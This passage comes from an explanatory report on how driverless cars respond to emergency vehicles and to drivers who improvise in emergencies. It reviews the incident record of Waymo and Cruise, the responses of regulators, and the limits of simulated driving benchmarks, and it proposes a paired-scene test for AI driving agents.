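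*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* proposes that automated vehicles could calculate surprise while driving. This would be a good way for a responding agent to notice that somebody has broken a norm, because it doesn't need a list of possible violations. But high surprise, like a low rationality coefficient, would not show why they broke it.

The developer would also have to choose how much surprise should trigger a response. The car will brake whenever a lorry wobbles in the next lane if the threshold is too low, and react as late as human drivers do if it is too high. One solution is to use a low threshold for mild responses, such as easing off the accelerator, and a higher one for emergency braking.

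### What a siren could change

None of the drivers in these experiments heard a siren first, but Schumann and colleagues' model suggests that one would help. The model reacts more slowly when it assumes that others will follow the norms. A driver who hears a siren can drop the assumption that every vehicle will wait at the red light, and resume it once the ambulance has passed. She would react as fast as the version of the model without the norm assumption, but would be overcautious for only a few seconds.

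This is a prediction, and the benefit may well be smaller in practice. A driver in a closed car with music playing may hear the siren late, or be unable to tell whether it is ahead or behind. If she knows only that an ambulance is somewhere near, she may stop in the middle of a junction or pull into its path. She has a definite legal duty to clear the way, but she cannot do so safely until she knows where the ambulance is.

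A driverless car could have an advantage here, because software can estimate a sound's direction by comparing it at several microphones. The car could also slow down when it first detects the siren and move aside only when it has located the ambulance. The father's horn is a weaker warning, since drivers often hear horns and rarely need to respond.

### What people expect of automated vehicles

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. They first asked what such a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, fairness, comfort and obeying the law.

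The experts then watched a video of an automated vehicle stuck behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Its passenger had an important meeting. Double yellow lines forbade overtaking, but the opposite lane was empty. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the law. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a vehicle should be able to depart from a rule, within limits, when strict obedience would undermine important values and the vehicle can justify the departure.

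The cyclist case is about the vehicle breaking rules, but some of the experts' more general answers are about other people breaking them. Two experts wanted the vehicle to signal a hazard early and brake for a driver who breaks the rules. A third thought it should take account of how people informally bend traffic rules, so that it can respond more safely when they do. A fourth wanted it to distinguish reactions from actions that serve a goal, which is close to the difference between swerving round a child and pulling out to overtake.

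The people who will ride in these vehicles may have different priorities from the experts. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liu and Liu in which participants preferred automated vehicles that protect their occupants above all else. Braking for an oncoming car is compatible with that preference, but stopping across the lane to shield a child may not be. Respondents to the Law Commission's consultation were divided over letting an automated vehicle mount the kerb for an emergency vehicle. Neither result shows how passengers would feel about the much smaller sacrifice of losing half a minute to the father.

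The experts also disagreed about how closely automated vehicles should follow local practice. One wanted them to adapt to how people yield in each region, while another wanted them to uphold legal standards where local habits are unsafe. These views are compatible if developers separate habits that help drivers predict one another from habits that are merely dangerous. A vehicle that yields in an unfamiliar way confuses people much more than one that doesn't speed past a school when other drivers do.

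The same distinction applies to the oncoming car. Regulators use a careful and competent human driver as their yardstick, but a driverless car doesn't need to copy the time people take to notice a threat or move a foot to the brake. There is still reason for it to move the way people expect, because an alert oncoming driver may be relying on that. Even a faster reaction has a drawback, since a car that brakes a second before any human would may surprise the driver behind.

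## The record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have carried passengers in American cities for several years, so there is a public record of how they behave when people around them depart from ordinary traffic patterns. Nearly all of the recent record concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, which provides more than half a million trips a week, according to a local news report, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

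Most of the known incidents involve police officers, firefighters and road crews rather than private drivers who improvise. Officials' signals mostly have fixed meanings, so they should be easier to handle than those of a father using his horn and hazard lights. Waymo's cars are very good at avoiding crashes, but they have repeatedly mishandled officials' signals.

### San Francisco's firefighters, 2023

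In 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department logged dozens of complaints about the driverless cars of Waymo and its rival Cruise, which General Motors controlled. Cars stopped in front of fire engines, entered streets that crews had taped off and drove towards hoses in the road. That January, firefighters broke the window of a Cruise car to stop it from running over their hoses.

That August, a fire engine on an emergency call moved into the oncoming lane to get round traffic at a red light, and a Cruise car entered the junction on green. Cruise said its car identified the engine almost as soon as it came into view, but had trouble predicting its path because the engine was on the wrong side of the road. The car braked too late, and the collision injured its passenger. Better cameras would probably not have helped, because the car had already detected the engine.

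Cruise lost its driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A California State Assembly committee paper lists Waymo as the only company permitted to deploy driverless cars commercially in the state.

### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out many of the city's traffic lights. Drivers in California must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo programs its cars to do the same. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service that evening.

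These remote staff answer a car's questions or suggest a path, but the car does the driving. A small team can support a large fleet, as long as the cars don't all need help at the same time. Suppose 60 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 120 a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, no car has to wait. If a blackout raises this to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 80 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request takes nearly seven minutes to reach the front of the queue.

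The cars had detected the problem and had the right rule for it, so the fault lay in their response, which was to ask a human. That is sensible when one car needs help, but in a disaster hundreds of cars need it at once, just when ambulances and fire engines most need clear roads. Waymo has since announced software that gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions with less delay. This reduces the backlog of requests but also removes some of the human checks.

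### Closed lanes

A different problem appeared on freeways in spring 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists six cases in Phoenix in April in which a car failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into a construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

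Waymo says the cars in the May cases may not have recognised the construction zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If the second explanation is right, the cars were themselves breaking a rule to avoid a danger, and they misjudged which danger was worse. The kind of rulebook that Censi and colleagues describe can produce this error if the developer ranks "avoid the slow vehicle ahead" above "stay out of closed lanes".

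The recall covered 3,871 cars. According to an updated version of the recall that NHTSA published in July, the remedy is software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported their return in late July.

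The software remedy also improved the car's response to authorised emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone.

### The regulator's letter

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to every developer of driverless systems to say that the agency had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some vehicles drove straight into emergency scenes, and some blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

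Morrison rejected the defence that these are rare "edge cases". The letter calls the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system lacks something it needs to do its job. Morrison noted that human drivers who obstruct responders face fines and even jail, asked developers to focus on the problem immediately, and promised to meet them by the end of the month.

Morrison's argument is convincing because a city has fires and medical emergencies every day, and a large fleet will meet many of them. But the letter names no company and gives no number of incidents, so it establishes only that the problem recurs. It also groups together faults that need different repairs, such as failing to detect a flare and detecting an ambulance but stopping in its way.

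### The traffic break on I-280

On Friday 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers made a traffic break on the northbound I-280 freeway in San Francisco to clear debris. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a driverless Waymo approached the line of stopped cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers moved their cars to block it, and one swerved into the gap. The Waymo then stayed in its lane with the other traffic.

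Other accounts describe bolder driving. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, says the car tried to speed past two patrol cars in the fast lane and then to get round the one that swerved. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. A fast pass would suggest that the software classified the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles, whereas edging forward and hesitating would suggest that it had low confidence about what they were doing.

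Whichever account is right, the car should have stayed back, as Utah tells drivers to do in a traffic break. Comparing the possible harms also supports waiting. Suppose that driving into a scene where people are working on the road does, on average, 1,000 times as much harm as waiting a few minutes. Passing is then worthwhile only if the chance that people are there is below about one in 1,000, and no car could be that confident the road was clear of people after finding police cars across a freeway.

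The other drivers' behaviour was also evidence. A whole row of cars had stopped on a freeway, which rarely happens without a good reason. A car that treated other drivers as sensors, as Afolabi and colleagues propose, could have inferred that something was wrong ahead without recognising a police car.

Barmann wonders whether Waymo's cars recognise the police only when their lights are flashing. The software may instead have treated the patrol cars like delivery vans or broken-down vehicles, which driverless cars have to be able to get round. Or it may have recognised the police and taken the gap for a route they had left open. The car's movements would look much the same in each case, so it is impossible to tell from the video which explanation is right.

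The officers had planned the traffic break, but Potter reports that they improvised the block. An officer swerving across another car's path to keep it out of a hazardous area is the closest thing to emergency improvisation in Waymo's recent record. The car stopped for the block without hitting anyone, so it handled the improvisation better than the traffic break, which is standard procedure. Braking for a car that cuts in is easier than respecting a traffic break, which requires a driverless car to understand that an empty stretch of road is off limits.

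### What California's restriction rests on

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, starting 11 November. The restriction became public on 17 November, and Waymo paused freeway trips everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

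News reports gave different reasons for the restriction. Barmann attributed it mainly to the traffic break, as did the summary of Campbell (2026), in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributed it to construction zones.

The DMV's explanation supports CBS News's account. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, said that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, Groveman says that the attempt to pass the traffic break on I-280 "also contributed". That incident was therefore a secondary reason, though it received much more attention than the construction zone entries.

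The incident that mattered most was on US Route 101 near Burlingame, where three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to 5 November. Rivers's summary of Waymo's later recall documents lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three may have involved the Burlingame cars, in which case Potter's date is wrong. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents.

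The traffic break may still have affected what Waymo must do to return. The DMV requires evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to both emergency vehicles and construction zones, so fixing only how they handle cones and closure signs would not be enough.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one of them for a fault involving closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that by 30 November Waymo still had no permanent remedy for that fault and was keeping all 4,488 driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. The DMV has given no date for lifting its restriction.

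### Signals that the cars obeyed too briefly

The other November recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating its software for this on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

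Waymo cars had a similar fault with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still extended.

In both cases the car detected the signal and at first responded correctly. A human driver remembers an officer's raised hand when a lorry passes between them. Software needs a similar rule that an order to stop remains in force until the car detects something that cancels it, such as a wave from the officer or the end of the flashing lights. The order also needs a way to lapse without such a signal, because an officer may walk away, and a car that waits for ever becomes an obstruction. Remote staff could help when this happens.

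The same bus report mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles. These features can conflict with the duty to wait, because a car near flashing lights has to stay put if the lights belong to a school bus but may have to move if they belong to an ambulance.

### Which step failed

The table sorts the incidents by the step that most probably went wrong. The main evidence is the companies' own accounts, which outsiders have little means of checking.

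| Incident | Most likely fault |
|---|---|
| Cruise car and fire engine, August 2023 | Meaning missed: the car saw the engine but mispredicted its path |
| Blackout, December 2025 | Wrong response: cars waited for remote staff to confirm |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Signal not recognised |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Signal not recognised, wrong response, or both |
| Officer directing traffic | Wrong response: the car did not keep following the order |
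| School buses | Wrong response: the car set off too early |
| Traffic break on I-280 | Unclear |

Only the Phoenix cases look like a simple failure to recognise a signal, and even there "did not recognise" could mean that the software missed the sign or detected it but did not understand it. Several of the other failures happened after the car had detected what it needed to, much like Autoware's crashes in testing.

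The sample is too small and selective to show which fault is most common, but it does show that one remedy will not fix them all. A developer who responded to the July letter by improving the detection of flashing lights would not have helped the cars stranded in the blackout.

### Emergency lights and cameras

In some conditions, the warning lights on emergency vehicles can make the scene harder for a car to see. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied this in *PaniCar*, partly in response to 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit parked emergency vehicles.

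A camera-based object detector gives each object a confidence score and reports only those that score above a threshold. A bright light shining into the lens creates flare, which hides parts of the image. As an emergency light flashes, the flare comes and goes, and the detector's confidence score for a car rises and falls with it. In the researchers' tests, the score repeatedly fell below the threshold, so the detector stopped reporting a car in plain view, then reported it again a moment later.

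They tested four object detectors, seven commercial driver-assistance systems and 14 patterns of emergency lighting. Existing software for removing flare was too slow or too weak for driving. Their method trains the detector to cope with emergency lighting. It raised the detector's average confidence by 0.20 and its lowest confidence by 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran in real time.

This is good evidence of a weakness in systems that rely on a single camera. It is much weaker evidence about Waymo, whose cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Camera flare does not hide a fire engine from either sensor. However, neither can show that a light is flashing red and blue, so even a Waymo depends largely on its cameras to tell whether a patrol car is responding to an emergency. A flickering detection could also explain why a car responds to an emergency vehicle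 and then stops responding, although the recall reports do not give this as the cause of the faults they describe.

A simple precaution is to make the software retain detections for longer. If it has detected a patrol car in eight of the last ten images, it should continue to treat the patrol car as present when the next two images show only glare.

### What the cars do well

Incidents that end well rarely make the news, but Waymo and its passengers have posted videos of its cars avoiding other people's mistakes, including vehicles coming the wrong way. These cases matter most in the two-car example. Waymo chooses which of its videos to publish, and passengers post the encounters that frighten them, so the clips show that the cars can avoid such mistakes but not how often they do.

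A widely reported crash in January 2026, in which a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, is harder to classify. The company said that the child ran out from behind a parked car and that the Waymo braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before the impact. According to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h, with more than five times the energy. The comparison assumes that the human would have approached at the same speed, but a careful driver outside a school at drop-off time might have been going more slowly. Two federal agencies are investigating the crash.

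Crash rates are better evidence because they account for miles driven. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), most of them at Waymo, found 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They estimated 2.8 for human drivers in the same places. A later study by the group covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, where other drivers' violations are a common danger. Potter reports that Waymo now claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries.

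Waymo employees did most of this work, and the human figures depend on adjustments for crashes that nobody reported to the police. But the difference is too large for those adjustments to explain fully, so Waymo's cars seem to protect themselves well when others drive badly, at least on city streets. Both studies used data from before the company opened freeways to its passengers in California, so they are not evidence that the cars are safe on I-280.

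### What incident lists cannot show

A fleet of driverless taxis can have a low crash rate and still behave poorly at emergency scenes. Suppose a fleet meets one such scene every 50,000 miles and mishandles one in ten. Over 10 million miles, it meets 200 and mishandles 20. At the rate in the first Waymo study, it has about six injury crashes over the same distance, compared with 28 for human drivers. If none of the mishandled scenes leads to a crash, the fleet's safety record looks excellent, although it has delayed 20 fire engines or ambulances.

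The lists of incidents have the opposite defect, because they leave out the encounters that went well. Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents happened within 40 days, which is about one for every 260,000 trips at half a million trips a week. This rate is not very informative, because most trips do not use a freeway and most freeway trips do not pass a closed lane. The share of closed lanes that the cars handled correctly would be more useful, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

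Official totals can mislead in the same way. The California State Assembly paper reports that companies told the federal regulator of 927 crashes involving automated vehicles in 12 months, and that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Dividing the crashes by the miles would not give a valid crash rate, because the crash total covers every company over one year, while the mileage covers only Waymo in California over nearly three years.

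There is no good benchmark for human drivers at emergency scenes either. People also block ambulances, drive into roadworks and misunderstand traffic breaks. A human driver who tried to pass the patrol cars on I-280 would probably have received a ticket and little public attention. Waymo's cars may be worse than people at handling these scenes, as the regulator's letter suggests, but the published counts cannot show by how much.

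Incidents also cluster. Five of the six Phoenix cases happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area, and three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so the cars tend to repeat an error in the same place, whereas one human driver's mistake has little effect on what the next driver does. Seven incidents may therefore reflect a single fault. The similarity can also be an advantage, because if the first car to enter a closed lane reported it at once, the company could keep the others away within minutes.

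### Whether the remedies work

Waymo can correct a fault in thousands of cars within weeks, but the results so far are mixed. The mitigations after the Phoenix incidents in April did not prevent the Bay Area incidents in May, and the June software did not prevent the 11 incidents in the autumn. The school-bus remedy looks worse. According to Claims Journal, the federal regulator opened an inquiry in November because most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

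The updates may have helped despite these repeated failures, since they could have prevented many other incidents and the fleet grew between the recalls. But Waymo has not published the figures that would show this, so regulators are right to ask for evidence before they let the cars back onto freeways. The update for officers' hand signals is too recent to judge.

Keeping the cars off freeways prevents freeway incidents, but it also makes trips longer and, as Barmann notes, suspends Waymo's service to San Francisco's airport. The same method works better on a small scale, when a company keeps its cars off a few streets around a fire.

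Under California regulations that came into force in 2026, emergency officials can send a driverless car company an electronic boundary, and the company's cars must leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The company must also answer calls from police, firefighters and other responders within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Police can now cite the company for its cars' traffic violations, which was difficult before because there was no driver to receive the ticket.

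A boundary works well for a scene that stays in one place. A car that has received a message not to enter a street does not need to recognise smoke, hoses or tape. But somebody has to send the message, and the first crew at a fire has more urgent things to do. The boundary therefore cannot protect the scene in the first few minutes, so cars still need to recognise a fire for themselves.

Neither time limit would have helped much on I-280. A car at 100 km/h covers more than 800 m in 30 seconds and 3.3 km in two minutes, and a traffic break moves along the road. The officers did not contact Waymo. They put a car in the way, as they would have done with a human driver.

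Training for responders has a similar limit. Waymo says it has taught more than 25,000 of them how to deal with its cars, for example by contacting its staff or moving a car that is blocking the road. This training can shorten a delay once a car is stuck, but it also gives firefighters an extra task at the scene, and a company could come to rely on their help instead of improving its software. How long blocked crews have to wait would be a better measure than the number of people trained, which reflects effort.

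Texas has taken a broader approach. Since May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, and must give the authorities a plan for how responders should interact with the cars. The state can suspend an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. The plan helps a fire crew deal with a stalled car, but it does not test whether a car will move aside on its own.

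San Francisco has also considered fines, which would at least make companies pay for each ambulance they block. Waymo's loss of its freeway business probably costs it much more than any likely fine, but a city can impose a fine for a single incident without showing that the whole service is an imminent hazard. Fines would need to allow for cases where the car had nowhere to go. Otherwise, a company might program its cars to drive away from every siren, even onto an occupied pavement.

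All these arrangements are for officials. The father on his way to hospital cannot draw an electronic boundary or send Waymo's staff an order, and no patrol car will block the road for him. He depends on the driverless car ahead to detect his horn and lights and pull over, and the published incidents and crash rates contain almost nothing about how often a driverless car would do so.

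## How to test an AI agent for this behaviour

A developer can stage the father's encounter with a driverless car thousands of times in a simulator. Several public tests already stage similar encounters, but most measure whether the car finishes its route without a crash, and few check whether it lets anyone through.

### Simulated scenarios and their scores

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public competition for driving software. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Traffic Scenarios* describes the situations that competitors face. Three of them are relevant here:

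- a vehicle on the cross street runs a red light;
- an emergency vehicle comes up from behind, and the tested car must let it pass;
- an oncoming vehicle enters the tested car's lane on a bend because of an obstacle.

CARLA's scenario with the oncoming vehicle is close to the two-car example. *Oncoming vehicle overtaking obstacle*, from the testing-software company Foretellix, describes a similar scenario on a two-lane road. In both, the oncoming driver has an understandable reason to cross the line. But CARLA's version calls for braking or moving to the side, which are also good responses to a sleeping driver, so a car can pass the test without inferring why the other driver crossed the line.

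The competition's scoring rules are in the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*. A car's driving score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c × n),

where n is the number of faults of each kind and c is the weight of that kind. The weight is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.4 for either running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle. One failure to yield on an otherwise perfect route therefore gives a score of 100/1.4, or 71. If the car can let an ambulance past only by crossing a red light, it gets 71 whichever it does, so the score gives it no reason to make way.

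The competition also allows cameras, radar and lidar but no microphone, so a competing car cannot detect a siren. ScenarioRunner, the software that stages the scenarios, requires the car to change lanes for the emergency vehicle. A good result would not show that the car can pull onto a verge or help to form a Spanish emergency corridor.

Bench2Drive, which uses CARLA, is the most common public test of this kind. It has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 scenario types. The AlignDrive system averages 89.07 out of 100 in the CARLA Leaderboard's *Bench2Drive* ranking. A high average can hide poor results in the few scenarios that matter here, so *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) usefully gives scores for each type. It tested five planners (programs that choose the car's path) and gave them the true positions of everything around the car.

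| Scenario | Lowest score of the five | Highest score of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle enters the lane on a bend | 44.9 | 88.9 |
| Emergency vehicle approaches from behind | 47.8 | 70.0 |
| Another vehicle runs a red light | 19.1 | 55.2 |
| Another vehicle takes priority at a junction without lights | 12.3 | 61.1 |

The 70.0 for emergency vehicles is probably a worse result than it looks. Bench2Drive uses CARLA's older scoring, which multiplies a car's score by 0.7 for a failure to yield. A planner that finished all five routes without ever letting the emergency vehicle past would get exactly 70.0, and two of the five planners did. One of them, PLUTO, succeeded on four of the ten routes that test giving way. Its score of 88.9 for oncoming vehicles suggests that all four successes were on the oncoming-vehicle routes.

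The planners were given the true positions, so perception errors did not cause their failures. When the researchers gave PLUTO the output of a camera-based system instead, its overall score fell only from 64.74 to 61.37. Five routes are too few for a reliable score on any one scenario. PLUTO scored 55.2 when another vehicle ran a red light and 12.3 when one took priority at a junction without lights, although the two situations are similar.

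The test software can also distort the results. In *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's controller often overrides a system's steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. This can cancel a swerve round an obstacle, so a system may fail an evasion test even though it chose the right manoeuvre. The override can also hide bad driving. When the researchers turned it off on a ten-route subset, the score of UniAD, a well-known system, fell from 53.42 to 19.76. A car that ignored its sensors and followed the route at a constant 18 km/h scored 48.57.

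### Recordings of rare events

Simulated scenes contain only what somebody thought to include, so some researchers collect unusual events from real roads. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 such recordings from Waymo, each 20 seconds long. These events make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. One of the 11 categories, special vehicles, includes scenes where the car has to pull over for an emergency vehicle. Others include oncoming vehicles that cut across the car's path and drivers who disobey traffic lights.

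For each scene, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths and score them from 0 to 10. They take off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. If the tested system proposes a path close enough to one of the rated paths, it gets that path's score. Beyond the permitted distance the score falls steeply, reaching a tenth of that path's score at twice the distance, but the final score is never below 4.

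The best system Xu and colleagues reported scored 7.986. Scores cannot fall below 4, even for a system that turns right where every rated path turns left, so 7.986 is only about two-thirds of the way from the worst possible score to the best. At 50 km/h, the margin after three seconds is 1 m to either side, which in the two-car example could be the difference between passing the other car and clipping it.

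This test also gives away part of the answer. The raters pick a moment when the recorded vehicle has already begun to react, and the tested system receives that vehicle's recent speed and acceleration. If the vehicle has started to brake, the system can continue braking without noticing anything.

Even collections of rare events contain few extreme ones. *nuReasoning* (2026) has 20,000 unusual driving clips, but only about 80 of them (0.4%) are in the highest difficulty band. Roadworks make up a large share of the collection. A developer who wants hundreds of examples of a driver swerving round a child will probably have to simulate them.

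### Why a replay cannot test interaction

A more basic limitation of recordings is that nobody in them reacts to the tested car. Suppose that in a recording of an encounter like the two-car example, the human driver moved right and braked, and the oncoming driver used the extra room to return to her lane. A developer replays the scene with a driverless car that holds its course. The oncoming car still returns to its lane at the same moment as in the recording, and the two cars pass. The driverless car gets full marks even though it made no extra room, without which a real driver might not have got back in time.

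A replay can also penalise good driving. If the driverless car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, a recorded car behind it will not slow down in response and may run into it. The test then counts a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

Researchers distinguish two main kinds of test. In an open-loop test, such as Waymo's, the system proposes a path but never drives it. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, and its actions change what it meets next. The term "closed-loop" can mislead, because the other road users may not react to the tested car. *DriveE2E* (2025) puts 800 real traffic scenes into CARLA and lets the car drive through them, so its view changes as it moves. But the other road users follow their recorded paths, which the paper acknowledges makes the interactions less realistic. The Leeds simulator study had the same limitation with human participants.

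Replays are still useful for testing whether an agent notices something. In the first half-second after a car crosses the line, its driver has barely had time to respond to anyone, so the recording is close to what would have happened. Replays become less useful the longer an encounter lasts, and they are of little use for half a minute with the father behind.

### Simulating people who improvise

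In a full closed-loop test, the other road users react too, so the developer needs a model of how they behave. Such a model is fairly easy to write for official emergency vehicles. *Emergency Vehicle Simulation*, part of the manual for the widely used traffic simulator SUMO, lists privileges the software gives them, such as overtaking on the right or driving on the opposite side of the road.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN-Bench*, link SUMO to CARLA so that the traffic around an emergency vehicle reacts as well. They define four levels:

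| Level | Siren | What the other drivers do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off, and the vehicle has no privileges | Drive normally |
| 1 | Off, but the vehicle uses its privileges | Drive normally |
| 2 | On | Change lane to clear its path |
| 3 | On | Pull to the edge of the lane and wait |

A simulated driver who has no room to move tries again a moment later, so delays and half-formed corridors arise without scripting. Level 0 is the most interesting for testing because it has the same road and traffic but no emergency. Zhu and colleagues did not include it in their first release.

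Existing software did poorly in these tests. None of seven trained prediction programs did better on average than assuming that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction. Of five vision-language models asked to judge the risk in video clips, the most accurate identified no near misses or collisions. But none of these programs had to drive, and the cameras were on the emergency vehicle, not on a car that had to get out of its way.

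Private drivers who improvise are much harder to simulate, because they have no list of privileges and little practice. Testers can compare simulated drivers with crash records. In Riexinger's data, about half of the drivers who drifted across the line braked before impact, so a test in which every drifting driver brakes will be too easy.

The test will also be too easy if the developer uses one model both to simulate other drivers and to help the driverless car predict them. The car would then predict the simulated drivers very well, whether or not it could predict real people. Using several models of drivers, and withholding at least one from the developer, reduces this problem. Better still, a person in a driving simulator could play the father while the AI agent drives the car ahead. These sessions would show whether agents that do well with simulated drivers also do well with people,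 although they are slow and expensive, and the person knows that no child is really hurt.

### An attentive human as the yardstick

Testers need to decide what counts as a good enough result, whichever simulator they use. Avoiding every collision is impossible because some drivers cross the line too late for anyone to escape. In 2022 Waymo published a method that compares its software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. The model predicts when such a driver would respond and how they would brake or steer. Waymo simulates the same conflict with each, then compares the collisions and expected serious injuries.

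Waymo applied this comparison to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software and the model each took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The software avoided 75% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%. The model avoided 62.5% and reduced the risk by 84%.

This is a demanding standard because the model is never distracted, unlike real drivers, who sometimes look at their phones. It resembles the "competent and careful" driver in British and UN rules, but it specifies a reaction that a tester can calculate. However, the comparison covered only 16 crashes, and the software avoided just two more than the model. Waymo built both the software and the model and ran the comparison. The other vehicles also followed their reconstructed paths, so the results have the same weakness as a replay.

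The method also tests only whether the AI agent protects itself. A car that stops in front of the father and stays there would pass because it avoided a collision, even though it blocks his way. To test whether the agent makes way for others, a developer would need to know how quickly attentive people do so, and nobody has good figures for that. The simplest way to get them is to put human drivers through the same simulated scenes as the agent.

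### A proposed test with paired scenes

Yu and colleagues point to a lack of methods for verifying whether automated driving systems behave safely and in a socially acceptable way in real time. The test proposed here is meant to fill part of that gap. Each scene with a real emergency is paired with a nearly identical scene without one, so an agent cannot do well by treating everything unusual the same way.

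| Scene with an emergency | Twin without an emergency | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| An oncoming driver crosses the line to avoid a child | An oncoming driver crosses at the same place while looking at her phone | Whether she brakes before the line |
| The father comes up behind with horn and hazard lights | A late commuter does the same | Whether he slows at junctions |
| A driver stops across the lane to shield a fallen cyclist | A driver stops across the lane to let out a passenger | Whether somebody is lying in the road |
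| A software agent asks to delete files because a disk is full | It makes the same request when the disk is half empty | The disk's own records |

The tester then changes one cue at a time. In the father's case, she might start with a car that is close behind, then add the horn, the hazard lights or the slowing at junctions, each on its own. This shows which cues the agent relies on. If it yields more often to a white van than to a red car, it has learned something irrelevant. Testing six cues this way takes seven scenes, compared with 64 for every combination. Some combinations are still worth testing, because the horn and hazard lights together are stronger evidence of an emergency than either is alone.

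A few pairs should look exactly alike to the agent, with the child completely hidden and the driver moving in the same way. An agent that can tell these apart is getting information that would not be available on a road, such as a label that the simulator attaches to the child.

Six results are worth reporting separately:

- Detection: how long after the first visible cue the agent changes its estimate or its driving.
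- Calibration of the inferred reason: whether about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance of an emergency really are emergencies.
- Missed accommodation.
- False accommodation.
- Delay, both to the person with the emergency and to everybody else.
- Harm to third parties, such as a cyclist at the edge of the road or a driver close behind.

Moving aside counts as false accommodation only if safety didn't require it. In the two-car example, the driverless car should brake in both scenes, so the useful comparison is what it does in the next second.

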